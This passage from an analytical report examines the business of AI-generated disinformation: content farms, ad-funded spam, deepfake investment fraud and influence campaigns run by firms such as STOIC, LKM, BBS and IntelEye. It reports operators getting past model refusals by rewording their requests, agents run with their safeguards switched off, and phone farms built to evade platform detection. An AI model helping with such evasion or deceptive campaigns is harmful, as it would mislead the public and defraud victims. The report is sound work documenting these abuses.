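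Some owners also earn money from "backlinking", which means placing links that help other websites rise in search results, as Manach describes in *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms* (Waugh, 2025). By July 2026, he had counted 15,000 French sites and believed that fewer than 300 publishers had launched more than three-quarters of them. About 100 of these publishers ran groups of more than 20 sites for purposes such as selling links. Because this income doesn't depend on readers, an almost unread site may still be profitable, although Manach says most of the sites exist to carry advertising.

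### The brands that pay for it

Brewster and colleagues report that in May and June 2023, NewsGuard analysts in four countries visited 55 AI-generated sites and saw 393 ads from 141 major brands, including banks, carmakers and department stores. Each ad appeared beside an article that still contained a chatbot error message. Google had supplied 356 of the ads.

The figure shows how easily a large company's ads end up on such sites, but not how much the companies spent there. At the average price of $1.21 per thousand, the 393 ads that the analysts saw would have cost 48 cents. Other visitors also saw ads, but nobody outside the exchanges knows how many. Most of the ads appeared on low-quality sites that did not spread misinformation. NewsGuard did not name the brands because they probably had not known where their ads would appear.

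NewsGuard has since found ads from Expedia, AT&T and YouTube on the false Coca-Cola story published by "News 24". Its *June Brand Risk Briefing*, from 2026, reports that 21 major brands had ads on content farms with fabricated stories about the disappearance of Nancy Guthrie. EU DisinfoLab's *AI Disinfo Hub* names Disney, Adobe and Amazon among these brands. The 2026 search covered only stories about this one case, so the drop from 141 brands to 21 does not indicate improvement.

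It is harder to establish whether false stories from these sites reach a wider public. In its March 2026 announcement, NewsGuard gave the example of a claim that two American senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine. NewsGuard said that the content farm CitizenWatchReport spread the claim and that Russian state media then amplified it before it reached large social media accounts in the United States.

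*Two U.S. Senators Did Not Spend $800K for a One-Night Hotel Stay* (Blachez, 2025), NewsGuard's original fact-check, gives a different account, which begins with conservative commentators posting screenshots from a US government spending website on 1 June 2025. The screenshots showed two real payments, of $403,172 and $411,643, to a Ukrainian organisation that helps arrange hotels for visiting officials. Neither record mentioned the two senators, and the contracts began two days after their visit. On 3 June, a post by the commentator Nick Sortor received 17.8 million views in a day, and Elon Musk's comment on it received 17.3 million. A post by the Russian state outlet RT received 25,000 views in two days.

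Blachez does not mention CitizenWatchReport. The site may have published the claim early, but in Blachez's account most of the audience came from two well-known people on X. Waugh gives a clearer example of a story spreading beyond the farms. Human journalists in France repeated a false claim that cars more than ten years old would soon need an annual inspection.

### Images and video on social platforms

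By 2024, spammers were filling Facebook pages with AI-generated images. Some pages sent users to content farms, while others tried to sell products that did not exist or to collect personal details. Facebook's feed showed the images to people who did not follow the pages, so even an obscure page could reach an audience.

Platforms also pay some creators directly. In 2025, the BBC investigated spammers who posted AI-generated pictures of invented Holocaust victims and earned money from a Meta programme that pays for popular content. One account, which gave its location as Pakistan, posted screenshots showing $20,000 in earnings from Meta and other schemes, and another of its posts seemed to show 1.2 billion views over four months. The BBC could not verify any creator's income. If both figures were correct and covered the same posts, the account earned less than two cents per thousand views,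 compared with the $3.63 assumed for a website. Creators paid so little per view have a strong reason to post in bulk and to choose shocking pictures.

Posts hostile to migrants and Muslims are among those that attract views. The British Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ) describes creators who mix nostalgia for an all-white Britain with AI-generated videos of people drowning in the English Channel to earn a share of the revenue from ads that Meta runs beside the posts. In another TBIJ case, a man in Pakistan who had memorised the Quran earned $1,500 a month from a single anti-Muslim Facebook page, according to Siasat's *Pakistani Muslim earns millions of views spreading anti-Islam hate in UK*. His pages included a deepfake of the British prime minister, Keir Starmer. When reporters confronted him, he said that he did not speak proper English and did not understand the posts. Meta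 deleted his accounts.

*Hate for profit* (2025), an analysis by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue with the Bureau, describes a larger network of anti-migrant pages with 1.6 million followers, run from Sri Lanka and apparently only for profit. Its operator claims to have earned $300,000, according to Tamil Guardian's *Sri Lankan influencer cashes in on UK anti-migrant disinformation*. But he runs an academy that teaches others to make money from Facebook, so he has a reason to advertise large earnings.

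Video is now cheap enough to produce for the same business. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) examines 26 channels with names that resemble those of news outlets. The channels used synthetic voices, and five also showed AI-generated presenters behind news desks. Most of their subjects were real, such as the negotiations over the war in Ukraine, but they also reported invented events in the same style. One video falsely reported that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv. Some channels published near-identical videos, and several switched together from Armenia and Azerbaijan to Ukraine, and later to Iran, as if testing which subject attracted the most viewers. On at least one channel, the video descriptions still contained a chatbot's suggestions for further edits.

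The figure of nearly two billion views probably overstates the audience for this material. It is the lifetime total for all 26 channels, and one channel accounts for more than a billion of it. The oldest channel dates from 2007, and DFRLab suspects that the older ones were ordinary accounts that someone turned into content farms in 2025. The total includes any views from before that change. DFRLab saw ads on the videos but could not determine whether YouTube was sharing the revenue with the channels.

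Sport attracts the same kind of spam. During the 2026 World Cup, fact-checkers in several European countries examined viral pictures of sexualised female fans who did not exist, wearing the shirts of Belgium, Germany, Argentina and other teams. EDMO's *Weekly Pulse* (2026), published on 25 June by a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, identifies payments from platforms as the main motive. It adds that such accounts often link to sites like OnlyFans, where their owners can sell explicit material. This explanation of the motive is plausible, but EDMO gives no figures for earnings or the number of accounts to support it. Other fakes from the tournament were political, including one that placed Adolf Hitler among German supporters, and some received millions of views, according to DW's *Fact check* (2026).

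The World Cup pictures led people to believe that invented people were real, which is fairly harmless if the viewer only presses "like". A group of 39 Facebook pages about ice hockey did more damage. Their managers, in Vietnam, invented "breaking news" that famous players had terminal brain cancer and used it to send fans to websites full of ads. One of these players had died in 2018. Meta removed the pages, which had about 244,600 followers, after an investigation by the news agency AFP.

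### From advertising spam to fraud

A page that earns money from ads can also be used to defraud its readers. PYMNTS's *AI Fake News Found Its Perfect Home in Google Discover* describes an operation that the security company HUMAN calls Pushpaganda. Its operators used AI-generated content to get into Discover and tricked readers into allowing browser notifications. They then used the notifications to send fake legal threats and financial scams, which could reach people long after they had left the page.

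HUMAN counted 240 million bid requests linked to the operation's sites in one week. A bid request is an offer of advertising space to potential buyers, and one visit can produce several, so the figure does not measure how many people saw the articles or lost money.

Other fraudsters use AI images to find likely victims. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a network of more than 500,000 accounts and pages that targeted people mainly in the United States. Operators filled Facebook groups with AI-generated pictures, celebrity bait and emotional religious or political posts, then told anyone who reacted that they had won a prize. To claim it, the person had to move off Facebook, hand over personal details and pay a fee. Meta classifies the scheme as gift-card fraud because the operators asked for payment in gift cards.

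The network's posts contained coded strings that Meta believes were used to track individual campaigns, as advertisers do. A small number of devices controlled a very large number of accounts. Meta linked the core of the network to people in Nigeria. Many users saw the pictures as ordinary junk and never reported them, which helped protect the next stage of the fraud.

Sellers of fake goods need less preparation. According to Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, "ghost stores" advertised on Meta's platforms as struggling local shops, with AI-generated images of their owners and premises. Customers bought clothes and bags because they believed they were helping a local business. EU DisinfoLab summarises a 404 Media report on sellers of seeds for exotic flowers that exist only in AI-generated pictures. Seeds take so long to grow that buyers often discover the fraud after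 the refund deadline.

### A deepfake investment advertisement, from creation to payment

Deepfake videos of public figures have become a primary tool for promoting fake investments, according to Meta's August report. The report divides all financial scams into five stages, which also describe how an investment advertisement leads to a payment.

The organisers first assemble people, devices and ways of receiving money, then prepare accounts, websites and the advertisement. For the video, they can take real footage of a finance minister or bank executive, clone the voice and alter the lips to match a new script. The accounts need to look established. Meta removed about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, created mainly in Pakistan, that it believes somebody was ageing for later use in scams. Meta thinks one group probably produced the accounts and another would have used them, although it could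 not rule out a single operator. If two groups were involved, this division of labour would meet one of the conditions for industrial scale.

In the third stage, the organisers pay the platform to show the advertisement and start building trust with whoever responds. The advertisement may link to a forged news article that appears to confirm the offer. TBIJ's *Facebook failed to block thousands of political ads peddling false information* (2024) counted more than 8,000 misleading ads on Facebook. Most promoted an investment scam, often using such articles. Some included AI-manipulated video. The organisers often move the conversation to another service, such as a messaging app, where someone can pose as a financial adviser.

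The victim pays in the fourth stage, and may pay more than once, because a fake trading account that seems to be growing can persuade them to deposit more. In the last stage, the organisers launder the money, close the accounts they no longer need and reuse the rest.

AI contributes most to the second and third stages. It can make the video, write the forged article, translate both and help with the conversation. Meta says AI has not automated the whole chain, because the organisers must still set up convincing financial companies, move money in ways that keep the victim's trust, and launder it.

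Paying a human editor $500 to make the video, instead of using AI, would hardly change the fraudsters' profit. For illustration, if the organisers buy 10,000 clicks at 50 cents each, they spend $5,000 on advertising. One victim who pays $10,000 covers that twice over, before the costs of staff and laundering. A content farm would need about 2.75 million page views to earn as much at the rate used above. The fraudsters gain more from AI if it makes the offer believable or lets them run it in a language they do not speak.

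Whom fraudsters impersonate also affects how believable a scam is. Meta reports that user complaints about the most frequently impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%, partly because of its detection systems. Over the same period, fraudsters switched from global celebrities to doctors, soldiers and local financial advisers, whose identities are harder to check. Some of the fall in complaints may therefore reflect this switch rather than a decline in fraud.

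Romance scams rely even more on conversation. One of the operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 was a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud their users. Romance scammers can also hold video calls with a deepfaked face, according to Indicator, which removes one of the few checks a cautious victim has.

### What Meta earns from scam advertising and what it removes

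Platforms earn money from fraudsters who buy advertisements. In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported that Meta had estimated in internal documents that scam ads could bring in as much as 10% of its annual revenue, or $16 billion. Indicator adds in its summary of the report that Meta keeps the money even when it removes the ads.

A Meta spokesperson called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said that the documents gave a selective view of the company's approach to fraud. If the estimate included ads that only looked suspicious, the true figure is lower, but Meta's reply, as Indicator quotes it, includes no corrected figure. Even a tenth of the estimated $16 billion would be $1.6 billion a year. These amounts are what advertisers would pay Meta, not what victims lost, and fraudsters who stay in business must take more from victims than they spend on ads.

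According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone had reported them. It also removed 10.9 million accounts associated with scam centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East. These centres run online fraud on a large scale, and according to Indicator many of their workers are trafficking victims forced to take part.

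These numbers show extensive enforcement but cannot be compared with the revenue estimate. Meta's summary does not include how many scam ads it missed, or how many people saw the ads it removed before they were taken down. The 92% is a share of the ads Meta caught, so it would be the same whether the company had caught half of all scam ads or nearly all of them. About 13 million ads stayed up until someone reported them.

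### How much of this fraud uses generative AI

The removal figures count ads made with AI together with ads made without it. Meta can identify fraudulent advertisers from their behaviour, devices and payments, so it does not need to find out how a video was made. Victims often cannot tell whether the scammer used AI, particularly if the conversation was in writing.

The best available evidence is descriptive. Meta's August report says that scammers used AI at every stage of their operations over the previous six months, and calls AI-generated content "a near-standard component" of many of the threats it tracks. That suggests widespread use, but a fraudster who translates one message with a chatbot would count as much as one who builds the whole scheme around a deepfake. Among the large networks in the report, the gift-card operation depended on AI-generated pictures, whereas unnatural Hindi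 names exposed the 575,000 dormant accounts, and simple software could have produced those names by combining lists.

The shares of scam advertising and of victims' losses that involve generative AI are therefore unknown. The $16 billion estimate covers scam ads of every kind, including those that use only a stolen photograph and a false promise, so it does not measure revenue from AI-generated fraud.

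## Cases of influence campaigns sold by private firms

Clients pay influence firms, unlike content farms or fraudsters, so a firm can profit from a campaign that hardly anyone sees as long as the client is satisfied. Clients may struggle to judge what they bought, because the firm can fake the likes and views it reports, just as it can fake people.

### Why clients hire a firm

Hiring a firm to run an influence campaign distances the sponsor from it, which Anthropic says gives the sponsor plausible deniability. Anthropic also says these firms serve people who cannot or do not want to build an influence operation themselves.

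Several intermediaries can stand between a campaign's sponsor and its accounts, so an investigator who traces the accounts reaches the intermediaries first. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a network run from France and Spain, with about 184,200 followers on Facebook, that promoted Russian interests to audiences in France and seven African countries. Meta traced it to freelancers who were probably working for Russians. They spent around $21,400 on ads and seem to have obtained some of their fake profiles from account farms.

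Firms also have resources that a ministry or political party may lack, such as established accounts, software to run them and experience of how platforms detect them. Sharing these among clients can lower the price. Suppose a system costs $300,000 to set up and each campaign costs another $50,000 to run. A client working alone would pay $350,000 for one campaign, while a firm with six such clients could cover its costs by charging each $100,000. If AI makes these systems cheaper to build, clients save less by sharing one, but they still have the same reason to hide behind a contractor.

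### STOIC in 2024

STOIC, a Tel Aviv political marketing and business intelligence company, is one of the few firms for which both a client and a campaign budget have become public. Arab News reports that documents cited by The New York Times indicate that an Israeli ministry allocated about $2 million for a campaign and hired STOIC to run it. Sato, in The Verge, identifies the client as the Ministry of Diaspora Affairs, which denied involvement.

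The campaign began in October 2023. Hundreds of fake accounts posing as Americans posted AI-generated comments aimed at members of Congress, including Hakeem Jeffries and Raphael Warnock. STOIC also set up three fake English-language news sites. The network attacked UNRWA, the United Nations agency for Palestinian refugees, and directed Islamophobic material at Canadian media, according to DFRLab's *Sockpuppet network impersonating Americans and Canadians amplifies pro-Israel narratives on X* (2024).

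Meta removed more than 500 Facebook accounts and 32 Instagram accounts. CTech's *Meta shuts down Israeli network pushing AI-generated propaganda in U.S. and Canada* reports that Meta also banned STOIC and sent the firm a letter demanding that it stop breaking the rules.

OpenAI, which called the operation Zero Zeno, found little if any engagement except from the network's own accounts. Some comments were off topic, such as one that complained about Qatar "buying up" America in reply to a post about Donald Trump's taste in music. The Israeli watchdog FakeReporter also concluded that the campaign had no widespread impact.

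If the ministry spent the full $2 million, it paid about $3,800 for each account that Meta removed, although STOIC also had accounts on X. At Musser's average of 44 cents a post, the same money would have bought about 4.5 million human-written comments, or more than 8,000 for each removed account. Comment writing was therefore probably a small part of what the ministry paid for, so AI could have made little difference to the price.

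Other marketing companies have since appeared in similar investigations. Meta's *Q4 2024 Adversarial threat report* links one network to DigitSol, a marketing firm from the United Arab Emirates with an office in Ghana. Meta removed the network before it built a real audience. In 2025, OpenAI attributed a spam operation to another marketing company, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025).

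### LKM Company

LKM Company, a French advertising agency, produced the 8,913 articles. Anthropic traced about 70 invented news sites to a single Claude account, which it linked to the agency. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other X accounts posted comments to make the sites look popular. The articles appeared in about 20 languages and focused mainly on the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

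Someone in France registered the sites' web addresses within a ten-week period in mid-2025. The sites looked like independent local newsrooms, but they all used the same hosting. Most of the commenting accounts were created in June and July of that year, and many had AI-generated profile photos.

The agency's software then sent Claude requests built on a fixed template, some for an original article and others for a new version of a real journalist's work. Claude had to reply in JSON, a format with labelled fields that other programs can read. The template also set exact character limits and required three or four links to other pages on the same site. Anthropic says the articles were designed to raise the sites' rankings in search engines. The software published them under the names of invented journalists.

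The network used three methods to give real news a political purpose:

- It rewrote one story with opposite political slants for different audiences.
- It added a political angle to stories that had none.
- It moved stories to unrelated countries and removed the original context.

Before language models, a firm that wanted the same story in opposing versions and several languages needed writers or translators for each one. With a model, it can instead change a few words in the instructions. The network's output was still modest, averaging about 127 articles per site. In 2023, World-Today-News.com, an ordinary content farm, took just over a week to publish as many articles as the whole network.

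#### How Anthropic exposed the network

Automation also helped to expose the network. On 11 September 2025, its sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the DRC and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. A human editor might have spread them over several days. The tone varied by region, and numerous X accounts shared the links in a coordinated way. Investigators then used the shared hosting to connect sites that looked unrelated, and an identifier in the hosting setup tied them to one operator.

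Anthropic rated the operation Category Two on the Breakout Scale because the content appeared on the network's own websites and X accounts but did not spread beyond them. The company says it stopped the network early, before it could find a real audience. But Anthropic's report covers accounts it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the network had at least four months after July to attract readers. Lack of time therefore only partly explains its poor results.

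#### Who might have paid

Anthropic inferred from the opposing slants that the network had paying customers. The material about the DRC is the best evidence of who they were. It generally supported the government on mineral deals and tensions with Rwanda. In the network's first weeks, the vast majority of the fake personas that followed its X accounts had links to the DRC, and the network's page about the country became its most popular. Anthropic thinks that one or more customers may have had an interest in the conflict, but it found no evidence that a government directed the work.

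The 318 articles about the DRC make up 3.6% of the network's output, roughly what two or three average sites published. That share hardly supports Anthropic's description of a "heavy focus" on the country.

The opposing slants could also have a commercial explanation. An agency seeking search traffic in many countries has a reason to give each audience the politics it likes, and could earn money from advertising or selling links. That would not explain the agency's 250 commenting accounts or its coordinated articles about Rwanda, so it may plausibly have had at least one political client. But the change of slant from site to site is weak evidence that different clients were paying for different sides.

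### BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri

Anthropic found clear links between the Turkish platform with a thousand fake accounts and BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. BBS offered customers a system for running their own campaigns, whereas LKM's sites published finished articles. BBS presented the product as a defence against cyber threats and disinformation, but advertised it in its documentation as a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem".

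The system's main target was Malaysia. Its builders loaded it with census data, election results and millions of voter records, then used this data to profile all 222 parliamentary constituencies and look for the country's most sensitive divisions, over race, religion and royalty. A thousand accounts spread evenly across the constituencies would be only four or five each, too few to give many voters individual attention, but they could still make a politician look more popular nationally.

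A dashboard control set how many artificial views a target should receive, and someone requested a million for the Malaysian prime minister. With a thousand accounts, each would have to supply an average of a thousand views. The system could therefore have generated some or all of the millions of views that the dashboard recorded for one senior official.

"Malaysia Pulse", the platform's fake news outlet, registered its web address on 10 May 2026. It rewrote Malaysian journalism and republished articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets with the attribution removed, which made foreign government messages look like local reporting. A linked YouTube channel posted only one video. Anthropic found no sign that the operation reached a real community and therefore rated it Category Two.

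The operators also produced dossiers that looked like intelligence reports and contained invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society organisations. Claude searched for supporting evidence and found none. It identified one dossier as material for political defamation and objected to wording that openly described a psychological operation.

These refusals slowed the work, but the operators switched to milder wording and continued to build the same system. Much of the job was ordinary programming, such as dashboards and tools for managing several accounts. Honest companies need these too, so a model given one component at a time may not detect the purpose of the whole system. Anthropic eventually banned the account.

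The company also sought a contract with Malaysia's national communications regulator, and Anthropic found no evidence that it got one.

### The Israel-based network and IntelEye

In its August 2026 report, Meta describes a larger operation run by people in Israel. The company removed 215 Facebook accounts, four Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts, and judged that the operators were probably working for several clients.

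The operators created brands that looked like local news sources, religious organisations or political activists. They aimed these at audiences in France, Britain, Australia, Iran, Togo, Gabon, Angola and the United States. Before France's 2026 municipal elections, some of the brands criticised candidates and warned of the "Islamization" of France. The messages were anti-immigrant and anti-Muslim in Britain and Australia, anti-government in Iran and Angola, and partisan in Togo and Gabon. A small cluster of automated accounts also commented on the New York mayoral campaign.

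The operators called their method "Mother-Child". A main account, apparently the "mother", posted the message, and clusters of crude automated accounts commented underneath. Software used an AI company's model to write comments that suited each post. The comments were meant to make the post look popular so that the platform would show it to more people. Meta calls these comments "contextually relevant", whereas STOIC's had sometimes ignored the subject of the conversation.

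About 248,000 accounts followed the network on Instagram and 32,500 followed its Facebook Pages, although the operators had spent only around $100 on ads. The accounts Meta removed could have made up at most half a percent of the Instagram followers, but the operators could have bought followers from someone else. Meta does not estimate how many followers were real people or say whether any changed their minds.

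This network comes closer than LKM or BBS to meeting the stricter test of industrial scale. It mass-produced comments automatically and probably used the same methods for several clients, which would meet the conditions of volume, automation and repeat sale. Meta does not explain how the operators divided the work or name any client or company.

#### The New York Times investigation

Three weeks later, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026), in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, reported that groups in Iran, China and Israel had given AI agents control of fake accounts. The groups had built the agents on Chinese open-weight models and, in most cases, switched off the safeguards. According to American officials, hundreds of agents opened accounts by themselves on platforms such as Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, then filled them with false posts. The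 officials considered the campaigns crude but were concerned that agents had handled every stage.

The Israeli campaigns came from two private firms, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026). The Post identifies one as IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company whose founders had worked for the spyware maker NSO Group. Before the Israeli election, about 1,000 of its accounts posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. The AI agents used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

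IntelEye's co-founder Maor Sellek told the newspaper that the company does not run influence campaigns and that the work was "defensive research and testing" of how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. Sellek said that IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts and given them to the agents, but that only about 1,000 worked. The agents left comments to boost engagement, with little success.

In that version of events, IntelEye's agents did not handle every stage, since the company bought the accounts ready-made. Posting on both sides of the argument fits an experiment, but it also fits a demonstration for future customers or an attempt to inflame a debate. The Post reports no client, so the commercial purpose remains unproven. Even if the research explanation is true, readers of the comments were deceived about who wrote them, as were readers in the University of Zurich's experiment on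 Reddit.

#### Whether they are the same operation

The published details of the operation in Meta's August report and the one in the Post's story about IntelEye differ in several respects, though both operations came from Israel, used about a thousand accounts and generated comments to boost engagement. The Post's story also quotes Meta's report, so readers could easily assume that both describe the same accounts.

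| | Israel-based network | IntelEye's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | People in Israel; no company named | IntelEye, Tel Aviv |
| Size | 1,259 accounts and four Pages removed | 10,000 accounts bought, about 1,000 working |
| Audience | Eight countries, not including Israel | Israelis, before an election |
| Use of AI | Comments requested through an AI company's software connection | Agents using a DeepSeek model |
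| Purpose | Probably paid work for several clients | Defensive research, according to the company |

The strongest reason to treat the network Meta described and the IntelEye operation as separate is that their audiences differ. Meta's list of countries includes France and Gabon but not Israel, while the reports about IntelEye concern Israeli politics. The technical difference matters less, because customers can also reach DeepSeek's models through a software connection. One company could have run both operations, and the second Israeli firm in the investigation could be behind the network Meta described, but no published evidence shows either link. Meta's description of influence for hire therefore can't be assumed to apply to IntelEye.

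### Firms that work for states

Governments also use contractors for long campaigns. A contractor's plans and sales documents may exaggerate what it can do, so its accounts and websites are more reliable evidence. Michigan Public reports that the operators of one operation, which OpenAI disrupted in 2025, used ChatGPT to write what looked like marketing material offering fake social media campaigns and help with recruiting intelligence sources. OpenAI found that these claims matched the operation's online activity. BBS, by contrast, advertised a military-grade system but had little visible success.

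#### The Social Design Agency

The Social Design Agency is a Russian IT and public relations company. Since 2022, Meta has linked it to Doppelganger, a campaign known for imitating the websites of real news organisations. Meta considers Doppelganger the most persistent Russian influence operation it tracks.

On Meta's platforms, the main campaign tries to run many ads that show a few words over a picture and don't link to a website. Meta calls them "memes to nowhere" and says its systems usually block them before anyone sees them. The campaign stopped in January 2026 for more than a month, then returned in March with ads aimed at Hungary before its election. In late May it targeted France and Germany again, but no longer Israel.

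People linked to the agency also started smaller campaigns. One used ten Facebook accounts, seven Pages and four Instagram accounts to promote supposed local news brands such as "Pulse Media UA". Its ads sent readers through a chain of web addresses to web pages that varied by the reader's location, which makes such sites harder to investigate. Its messages were about the cost of living, weariness with the war in Ukraine and President Zelensky's legitimacy. About 1,300 accounts followed the Pages.

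Other researchers have seen much more activity outside those small networks. The monitoring company Alethea found that Doppelganger had used more than 1,000 fake accounts to publish about 150,000 posts in three days, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Alethea* (October 2026). That is at most about 50 posts per account per day, which simple software can easily produce. The accounts impersonated leading Israeli and French media, so the campaign had returned to Israel by then. These figures don't measure how many people read the posts.

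#### Contractors and opinion polls

Another Russian organisation, ANO Dialog, is a state-linked non-profit that the Moscow city government founded in 2019. The US Department of Justice attributed early Doppelganger infrastructure to the Social Design Agency, ANO Dialog and a third organisation. Meta found that Doppelganger and a recent ANO Dialog network had outsourced work to the same contractor. The LKM and BBS cases lack such direct evidence of the division of labour.

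ANO Dialog and the Russian public relations firm US-Media ran a campaign that combined propaganda with opinion research. In Moldova, a fictitious institute asked people leading questions, and the operators advertised the answers as trustworthy statistics.

In the United States, the campaign planted favourable articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a representative of the Russian president, on sites that publish material for a fee. It also promoted genuine articles about him from Reuters and Politico, which made the campaign harder to recognise from its content alone. The campaign surveyed Americans on whether they viewed him positively. Such surveys could give a client better evidence of a campaign's effect than likes do, although Meta does not publish the results.

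#### Russian, Iranian and Chinese operations for comparison

Some operations that serve a state have no known contractor. One is the International Burke Institute, which presented itself as a research body in Israel but which Meta linked to people in Russia. It published a "Burke Sovereignty Index" to support the claim that countries were losing their independence to the United States, NATO and the European Union. Its operators used AI to invent analysts and former officials, and made videos of these invented people speaking to the camera.

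The institute's website also listed real scholars, including Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky, among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to these experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some of them credited to the wrong author. The ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI banned had been used mainly to write social media posts promoting the site.

An Iranian network that posed as activists, students and designers in American cities shared anti-Republican memes, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). Its operators tagged real journalists and politicians and invited them to collaborate on content. AI generated only some of the material. The table compares this network with the others, using the figures in Meta's report.

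| Network | Accounts and Pages removed | Facebook Page followers | Instagram followers | Ad spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel-based network | 1,263 | 32,500 | 248,000 | $100 |
| Freelancers in France and Spain | 38 | 184,200 | 5,400 | $21,400 |
| Social Design Agency, one network | 21 | 1,300 | Not given | Not given |
| ANO Dialog and US-Media | 141, plus three groups | 8,000 | 900 | Not given |
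| Burke Institute | 24 | 200 | 200 | $6,400 |
| Iranian network aimed at Americans | 35 | None listed | 79,400 | Not given |

Of the six networks, the Burke Institute had the smallest following, despite having some of the most elaborate AI content. Its operators spent at least $16 on ads for every follower. The Iranian network had roughly 200 times as many followers with a similar number of accounts, perhaps because people share memes more readily than think-tank reports. Better AI-generated personas did not guarantee an audience, although six networks are too few to isolate the effect of AI, and some of the followers may be fake.

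OpenAI has also banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably came from China, which it describes in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

### Which campaigns become known

Every network in the influence chapter of Meta's August report used some form of generative AI. This is good evidence that the technology has become normal among the operations Meta catches, but weaker evidence of how much they depend on it, because one AI-generated profile photo is enough to count. The chapter gives the number of accounts for twelve networks, and it describes four of them without mentioning a particular use of AI. Meta also wrote in August that it had not yet seen malicious groups use AI agents extensively at scale.

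We know of these cases only because somebody detected them. Careless operators are easier to catch, which can make the whole trade look less competent than it is. Suppose that half of 100 campaigns are careless, and that investigators catch 60% of the careless ones and 10% of the careful ones. They would find 30 careless campaigns and five careful ones, so about 86% of the known cases would be careless.

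The companies that publish the cases also see different parts of them. Anthropic can read what a customer asks Claude to produce, but it cannot study a campaign that uses only a downloaded model. It selects the most notable cases for publication, and it sometimes closes an account before an operation has launched, so its collection will include campaigns that had little chance to reach an audience. The operations in its report with the widest real audiences used state broadcasters, which already had listeners.

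Meta sees accounts and followers on its own platforms and detects networks mainly through their behaviour. It found the Burke Institute and the DigitSol network after receiving information from OpenAI. Such cooperation improves investigations, but the same operation can then appear in two companies' reports, so adding up their cases would count some campaigns twice.

These selection effects make it impossible to estimate the size of the market, or the share of campaigns that fail, from the published cases. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, concludes that AI can improve the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that questions remain about whether these campaigns influence public opinion. Prices are also uncertain, because AI developers and platforms can examine prompts and accounts but rarely see contracts. Neither Anthropic nor Meta names a client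 of LKM, BBS or the Israel-based network, or reports what anyone paid.

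## Cases of deceptive marketing and lobbying by ordinary businesses

Some companies that sell real products, such as food supplements or gas heaters, pay for praise from invented customers or messages from supposed citizens who oppose a new regulation, even though they don't need to deceive anyone to stay in business. Generative AI can write these testimonials and messages and create faces for the invented people. In several of the best-known lobbying cases, however, the evidence that AI was used is weaker than the evidence of deception.

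### Fake reviews

A seller can produce fake reviews by giving a language model the product's name, a star rating and a few details about an imaginary buyer, then asking for as many versions as needed. Posting them is harder because every review needs an account that the shopping site accepts, and if the site marks reviews by people who bought the product, somebody has to order it.

Suppose that placing one review costs $8 in goods, site fees and payment to the account's owner, or $8,000 for a thousand reviews. Paying people to write them would add $440 at Musser's average of 44 cents a post, while generating them with Claude Haiku 5.5 would add about four cents, at 80 tokens per review. AI would cut the total cost by only 5%. It would save a larger share on sites that accept reviews from anyone. AI can also vary the wording, which makes a batch from one seller harder to recognise.

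Counting AI-written reviews would not show how many reviews are fake, because a real customer may ask a chatbot to tidy up an honest complaint, and a seller can pay a person to invent praise. Many reviews are also as short as social media posts, which AI detectors handle badly. Better evidence would be who owns the account, whether that person received the product and who, if anyone, paid them, but usually only the site and the seller have those records.

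### Invented influencers and customers

A synthetic influencer is an invented person who appears in AI-generated pictures or videos and posts as a real person would. Indicator reports that Instagram is full of sexualised examples, and that agencies represent them as if they were real. An openly fictional character can model clothes without misleading anyone, but a testimonial claims personal experience. If a synthetic influencer recommends a supplement by saying she has taken it, her testimonial is false even if the supplement works.

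Companies can also use fake personas to sell to other businesses. One co-founder of a sales company boasted on X about "fake female linkedin accounts" that messaged potential customers, and said his best persona was a divorced 42-year-old called Claire. The other co-founder told Indicator that the company used no fake accounts and that almost everything in those posts was satire. Such boasts are weak evidence on their own because marketing firms have a reason to exaggerate their cunning.

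Advertisers can also deceive people without synthetic content. Indicator found that an AI-powered study app had run thousands of ads on TikTok and Instagram without labelling them as ads. Some showed staged arguments between students and teachers, which viewers could mistake for real ones.

### Doublespeed

The start-up Doublespeed sells invented influencers and distributes their posts. 404 Media's *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of ‘Synthetic Influencers’ to Manipulate Social Media* quotes the company's offer to "orchestrate actions on thousands of social accounts". AI generates the accounts and their posts, and a person does the last 5% of the work as "touch up". The posts go out from real phones. According to the company's website, the phones imitate natural use so that the content appears human to the platforms' software.

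The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invested $1 million in Doublespeed. Clients pay between $1,500 and $7,500 a month, according to *AI "Phone Farm" Startup Gets Funding from Marc Andreessen*. Part of that presumably covers making videos, but clients could generate videos without Doublespeed. They probably buy the service for its phones, which help keep the accounts from being shut down on platforms that look for automation.

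A hacker then gained control of the system. 404 Media reported that the breach exposed more than 1,000 phones and at least hundreds of AI-generated accounts. The accounts promoted products, often without the required advertising disclosure. The products included supplements and apps, according to Shopifreaks' *Hack exposes a16z-backed Doublespeed’s 1,000-phone AI farm* (2025), and the hacker could see the proxies that helped the accounts evade platform rules. He said he had reported the weakness to Doublespeed on 31 October and still had access when 404 Media published its story.

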